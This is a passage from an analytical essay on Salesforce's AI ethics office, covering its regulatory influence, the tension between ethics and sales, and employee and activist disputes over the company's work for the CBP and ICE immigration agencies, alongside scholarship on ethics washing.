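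Goldman and Baxter also believe that guardrails help adoption. When Salesforce released its AI policy in 2023, Goldman said it would let customers use the company's products with confidence, Tech Newsday reported. A bank's legal department is more likely to approve an agent if it can see what the agent will refuse to do and when it will pass a case to a human.

The office and the company favour rules that become stricter as the risk of a use rises. Salesforce has signed the EU AI Pact, agreeing to identify which of its systems are likely to be high-risk under the AI Act, and has recommended energy-efficiency standards for high-risk systems. This position is reasonable, since an AI agent that tracks parcels needs less scrutiny than one that assesses loans. It also suits Salesforce, whose main products help with sales and customer service and would mostly face light rules. Marc Benioff was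 blunter in September 2026, when he told AI companies to regulate themselves or get sued (Herrera, 2026, *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*).

The office's staff can press these views on governments directly. Besides Goldman's seat on the US National AI Advisory Committee and Baxter's role at Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, Salesforce's 2025 report lists the company's involvement in UNESCO's business council on AI ethics, Singapore's advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data, and state task forces in Oregon and Washington. It also lists a US Department of Homeland Security board that was no longer active when the report came out. Such bodies need people who know how companies build and sell AI, but those people have an interest in rules their employer can easily meet. The seats are evidence that governments value the office's expertise, but not that its checks work.

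### Whether ethics is a way to sell

An obvious objection is that a supplier's ethics work exists to sell its products. Salesforce is fairly open about the connection. It called the AI policy central to its business strategy, and on the publisher's page for Goldman's book, Benioff recommends the book as a guide to a future that "drives business value and expands human potential".

Salesforce argues that ethics and sales do not conflict, because its customers pay for trust. It told the OECD that its large business customers require accuracy, privacy, security and protection against bias. The argument holds for many risks, since a company whose AI agent leaks customer records or insults a buyer suffers directly and will pay a supplier to prevent it. The commercial motive may also protect the office, because executives are less likely to cut a team that helps win contracts.

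But the argument is much weaker when the harm falls on someone who isn't the customer. A bank that wrongly refuses a thousand applicants may never find out, and might save money by removing the loan officer who would have caught the mistakes. Some of Salesforce's rules, including its bans on payday lending decisions and public campaign material, protect such people at a possible cost in sales. In 2017, before the office existed, the company also decided not to develop facial recognition. Salesforce could give up these markets fairly cheaply, though, and it has not published a case in which it lost a major customer or an important launch because of the office's concern for outsiders.

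## The dispute over immigration agencies and whether the office can restrain the company

When an immigration agency uses Salesforce's software, any harm falls on people who have no contract with the company and no say in its sales. Employees, charities and protesters have objected on their behalf, first in 2018 over the border agency, CBP, and since 2025 over Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants inside the country.

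### The border contract and the refused donation

In June 2018, before the office existed, Benioff decided to keep the CBP contract. On the day of his memo to staff, Salesforce pledged $1 million to groups helping the separated families. Fortune's *Marc Benioff Is ‘Proud’ of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018) reported that the company would also match employees' donations and that Benioff had written to the White House urging an end to the separations.

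The company had tweeted on 26 June that it was not working with CBP on the separations and was "not aware" of the agency using its services for them. In July a spokesperson referred reporters to tweets by Benioff, which ITPro's *Salesforce in fresh row over US immigration policy* quoted. Benioff wrote that Salesforce did not work with CBP on separating families, that CBP followed the terms of service and that Salesforce had no agreement with ICE. He left out the "not aware" qualification.

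Salesforce offered $250,000 of the money to RAICES, a Texas nonprofit that was raising funds for the families. Its executive director, Jonathan Ryan, said he would take the money only if Salesforce cancelled the contract. The company would not, so Ryan turned down the offer, which he called an "effort to buy your way out of ethical responsibility" (Bach, 2018, *Why a Nonprofit That Helps Separated Migrant Families Turned Down a $250,000*).

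Salesforce defends its work for CBP by distinguishing the agency from any one of its policies. CBP also inspects cargo and checks travellers at airports, and the company said its work mostly helped the agency recruit and deal with the public. If selling such tools makes a supplier responsible for everything an agency does, the firms that provide its email and payroll are responsible too. Few companies could then serve any government, since most governments do something that a supplier's staff find abhorrent. A defender could add that elected officials and courts should settle border policy, and that a federal judge ordered the government to reunite the families that same week.

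Ryan answered that the software was an "operational backbone" for CBP and therefore directly supported its policies, according to The Hill's *Immigrant rights group rejects $250k donation from company with Border Patrol contract*. The reasoning is that a supplier cannot choose which of an agency's activities it helps, because an agency that recruits faster and runs more smoothly can do more of everything, including what the supplier opposes. In an open letter, 22 Salesforce customers similarly argued that the company was enabling CBP to violate human rights for as long as it kept the contracts.

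Both arguments go too far if taken alone. Ryan's would make almost any supplier to CBP blameworthy, unless he added that some harms are grave enough to rule out even ordinary help. Salesforce's would make almost any sale acceptable, short of software written for the abuse itself. The charge about the donation is also a little unfair, because the money would have paid for real help whatever the company's motive. But RAICES had already raised tens of millions of dollars and could afford to refuse, and its refusal made Salesforce choose publicly between the gift and the contract.

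### The offer to ICE

In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal Salesforce documents about winning business from ICE. According to the Washington Examiner's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE contract pitch*, a five-page memo dated 26 August explained how the company could help with "talent acquisition" as ICE hired 10,000 officers and agents, nearly tripling its workforce. A spreadsheet listed ICE "opportunities", the company's term for possible contracts. A presentation described how AI could help the agency analyse information from its tip line and strengthen investigations.

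Salesforce replied that it had also worked with the Obama and Biden administrations, and that Microsoft, IBM and Palantir had contracts with ICE. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the company began selling to the government to please President Trump, but it differs from the company's defence in 2018, when Salesforce said it knew of no link between its software and the policy that people objected to. The software use proposed in the 2025 memo would have had such a link, because its purpose was to enlarge the force that carries out deportations.

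Action Network's petition *Tell CEO Marc Benioff No Salesforce AI for ICE Hiring* argues that no technology company should help ICE hire while ICE officers carry out violent raids and arrest citizens, journalists and protesters. One could reply that an agency hiring 10,000 people quickly needs good software to screen out unsuitable applicants. Whether the software would do so depends on what ICE asked it to select for, which press accounts of the memo do not describe.

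In February 2026, at a company meeting in Las Vegas, Benioff asked employees who had travelled from abroad to stand, then joked that ICE agents were in the building to watch them. "The room groaned," one employee wrote in a message quoted in 404 Media's *Marc Benioff 'Jokes' ICE Is Watching Salesforce Employees*. More than 1,400 employees signed a protest letter that week. They wrote that they were "deeply troubled" by the reported pitches, according to HR Brew's *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff’s insensitive ICE comment* (2026), which took the text from CNBC. They wanted Benioff to denounce ICE's recent actions, bar immigration agents from using Salesforce's software and support a federal law reforming the agency, according to Martin's *Marc Benioff’s ICE ‘Joke’ Sparks Huge Community Backlash* (2026), which cited Wired. Salesforce did not respond to HR Brew's request for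 comment.

In August more than 630 people and Buddhist congregations signed a letter asking Benioff to end contracts with ICE and sign a pledge supporting free elections. They were followers of the monk Thích Nhất Hạnh, who had a "dramatic influence" on Benioff, according to Madrid-Lilly's *The Buddhist Community Calling Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff to Action* (2026). On 15 September about 100 people demonstrated outside Dreamforce, the company's annual conference in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *Dreamforce protestors demand Marc Benioff ‘support democracy’* (2026) reported that they had several loosely connected demands, including an end to ICE contracts and better treatment for security guards. One protester estimated that only a tenth of the passing attendees took a flyer.

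It isn't clear whether Salesforce has an ICE contract to cancel. The protesters and 404 Media refer to existing contracts but do not identify one. Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026) describes the employees' letter as a call to cancel "potential business". The Department of Homeland Security, the parent of both ICE and CBP, is a long-standing customer, according to TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave*, but that does not show what ICE itself buys. Gazetteer SF reported in September that it was unclear whether Salesforce had given up on ICE's business.

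Goldman, the office and the council appear to have made no public statement about the ICE pitch, the joke or the letters. The press accounts do not indicate whether anyone consulted them before the memo went out. They might have objected in private or never seen the memo, so their silence does not show that they approved.

### The border contract under the five questions

The office has published no assessment of the CBP contract. Its five-question framework can still show where the two sides disagree, but the answers below are illustrative and don't record any decision by the office.

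Salesforce and RAICES differ most over how directly the technology is linked to the harm. Salesforce would say that recruiting staff and answering the public are several steps away from taking a child from a parent, while RAICES would say that the agency could not carry out its policies without the systems it runs on. According to the World Economic Forum study, when the office's staff set priorities, they consider an issue in relation to the Salesforce product rather than in the abstract. This favours the company because it draws attention to what the product does rather than what the agency does.

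The answer could still change depending on how CBP used Service Cloud. The employees said in their 2018 letter that the agency used it to manage "border activities", and Salesforce does not seem to have explained what those were. The company's distinction is convincing if officers used the program to answer importers' questions about cargo, but it mostly fails if they used it to manage the cases of people in custody.

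The two sides are closer on values, since Benioff himself called the family separations immoral. But the guiding principles cover only direct use and direct harm, so Salesforce could condemn the policy and still find no breach of them. The employees appealed to equality, a core company value that has no such limit.

Leaving might have done little good, because CBP could have bought similar software elsewhere and Trump had formally ended the separations before the employees sent their letter. Critics could answer that replacing a system takes time and money, and that a well-known supplier's departure would have put pressure on other suppliers. The company's doubts about leaving are reasonable, but it adopted its firearms rule despite having similar reasons to doubt that the rule would work.

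Legal and political considerations probably favour keeping the contract. CBP is a lawful agency, and a supplier that drops one part of the federal government may find other parts less willing to buy. Critics would point to the judge's order as a sign that the policy was legally doubtful, though the order concerned the government's conduct, not its suppliers'.

Both sides can cite examples for the last question, which is what other technology firms are doing. In 2018 critics could point to Google's decision not to renew its Pentagon contract. Salesforce made the same kind of argument in 2025 by naming other companies that work with ICE. A few months later the French technology company Capgemini announced that it would sell its US subsidiary, which had a contract with ICE, giving critics a more recent example.

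### A rule for every customer

If the office concluded that the CBP contract was wrong, it would still need a rule that applied to every customer. A ban on using Service Cloud to recruit armed officers would also apply to city police forces. A ban on using it to manage detention would also apply to prisons, and perhaps to lawyers who track detained clients, unless the office wrote an exception for them. Each broader rule would lose the company more customers and make it more enemies, so the company could agree that CBP had behaved badly and still reject every rule that would have removed the agency as a customer.

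Something similar happened in 2022, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. More than 4,000 employees called on Salesforce to drop the National Rifle Association (NRA), according to Gizmodo's *Thousands of Salesforce Employees Want Company to Break Ties to NRA*. They feared that the NRA would use the company's marketing software to "sow fear, sell guns, and abet future atrocities". Some colleagues objected that cutting off the NRA would be too selective, since it had not technically broken the law. Benioff and Bret Taylor, then co-chief executives, told staff that the company would not bar specific customers. A short post, *Salesforce to employees*, quotes their answer from a recording that the news site Protocol obtained.

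The firearms rule did not help the employees because it restricted the sale of certain guns, and they said the NRA used the software mainly for marketing and fundraising. There is a good reason to leave such a customer alone, since a company that drops one lawful organisation because its staff dislike it will have trouble explaining why it keeps the next. But the same principle protects a customer whose conduct is much worse than its use of the software.

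The principle is a weaker defense of the ICE pitch. Customers deserve some protection from losing a service they rely on, but nobody has a similar claim to receive a sales memo. Salesforce could have declined to seek ICE's recruiting work without changing its Acceptable Use Policy or cutting anyone off. The office's policy process, as the World Economic Forum study describes it, begins with a concern about how people use a product and does not include a check on which customers the sales staff pursue.

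The company could also turn one of the 2026 letter's demands into a rule by banning immigration agents from using the software. The ban would single out a type of user, but it could apply to every country's immigration service without naming ICE. It would be blunt, since it would also stop an agency from using the software to answer visa questions. The AI Acceptable Use Policy might already restrict part of the tip-line proposal, because it forbids customers to categorise people by their likelihood of committing a crime. Sorting tips by subject or location would probably still be allowed.

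### Ethics staff and the executives above them

Some scholars suspect that companies set up ethics bodies mainly to protect their reputations and keep regulators away, a practice they call ethics washing. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, argued that ethics can become an easy substitute for law, and proposed tests for telling serious efforts from empty ones. The tests include consulting outsiders, independent outside oversight, and openness about why an organisation took a decision. He was writing about the technology debate in general, not Salesforce. By his tests, the company would do fairly well on consulting outsiders but badly on oversight and openness, since it picks its own advisers and does not publish their advice.

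*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) gives a more sympathetic picture of the employees responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. It draws on interviews with these "ethics owners", who had to fit their work to beliefs that already governed the business, including a faith in technical fixes and in the market. On that account, an ethics officer will find it easier to win support for a safeguard that customers want than for a decision to drop customers.

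Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and ethics was hard to express in the metrics those companies reward. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the workers depended on. Those who raised problems took a personal risk, especially if they were from marginalised groups.

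Both interview studies describe the industry, so some of their findings may not apply to Salesforce. The company has reduced the first of these problems by putting ethics goals into product teams' plans, and its main reorganisation gave Goldman more teams to run. The evidence that her office depends on executives comes from its own staff. In the World Economic Forum study, Christina Zhang credits its early growth to investment from the company, including "a mandate from our CEO". The study treats such backing as a strength, and for most of the office's work it is. It becomes a weakness when the office would need to oppose a decision by the chief executive, as it would have over CBP. The employees and protesters seem to have understood this, because they addressed their demands to Benioff.

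### The business Salesforce has turned away

Salesforce has accepted some lost business, so the claim that the office exists only for show is too strong. Futurum Group's *Salesforce Takes a Very Public Stand Against Guns* called the firearms rule an ultimatum to retailers to change or use another company's software. Salesforce wrote the restriction into its contracts and kept it there after the publicity had faded, though a company concerned only with its image could have condemned gun violence without changing its contracts.

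The sums involved in the decision about guns were small, however. In January 2026 Salesforce (2026) announced a US Army contract worth $5.6 billion, which Martin reports will run for ten years. If the Army spends the full amount, it will pay an average of $560 million a year, several hundred times what an analyst thought the outdoor retailer Camping World spent with Salesforce. The federal government is also the company's biggest customer, according to the Washington Examiner. Salesforce would not necessarily lose the Army's business if it refused to work with ICE, but an executive weighing the office's advice would have to consider that risk, which was absent from the decision about guns.
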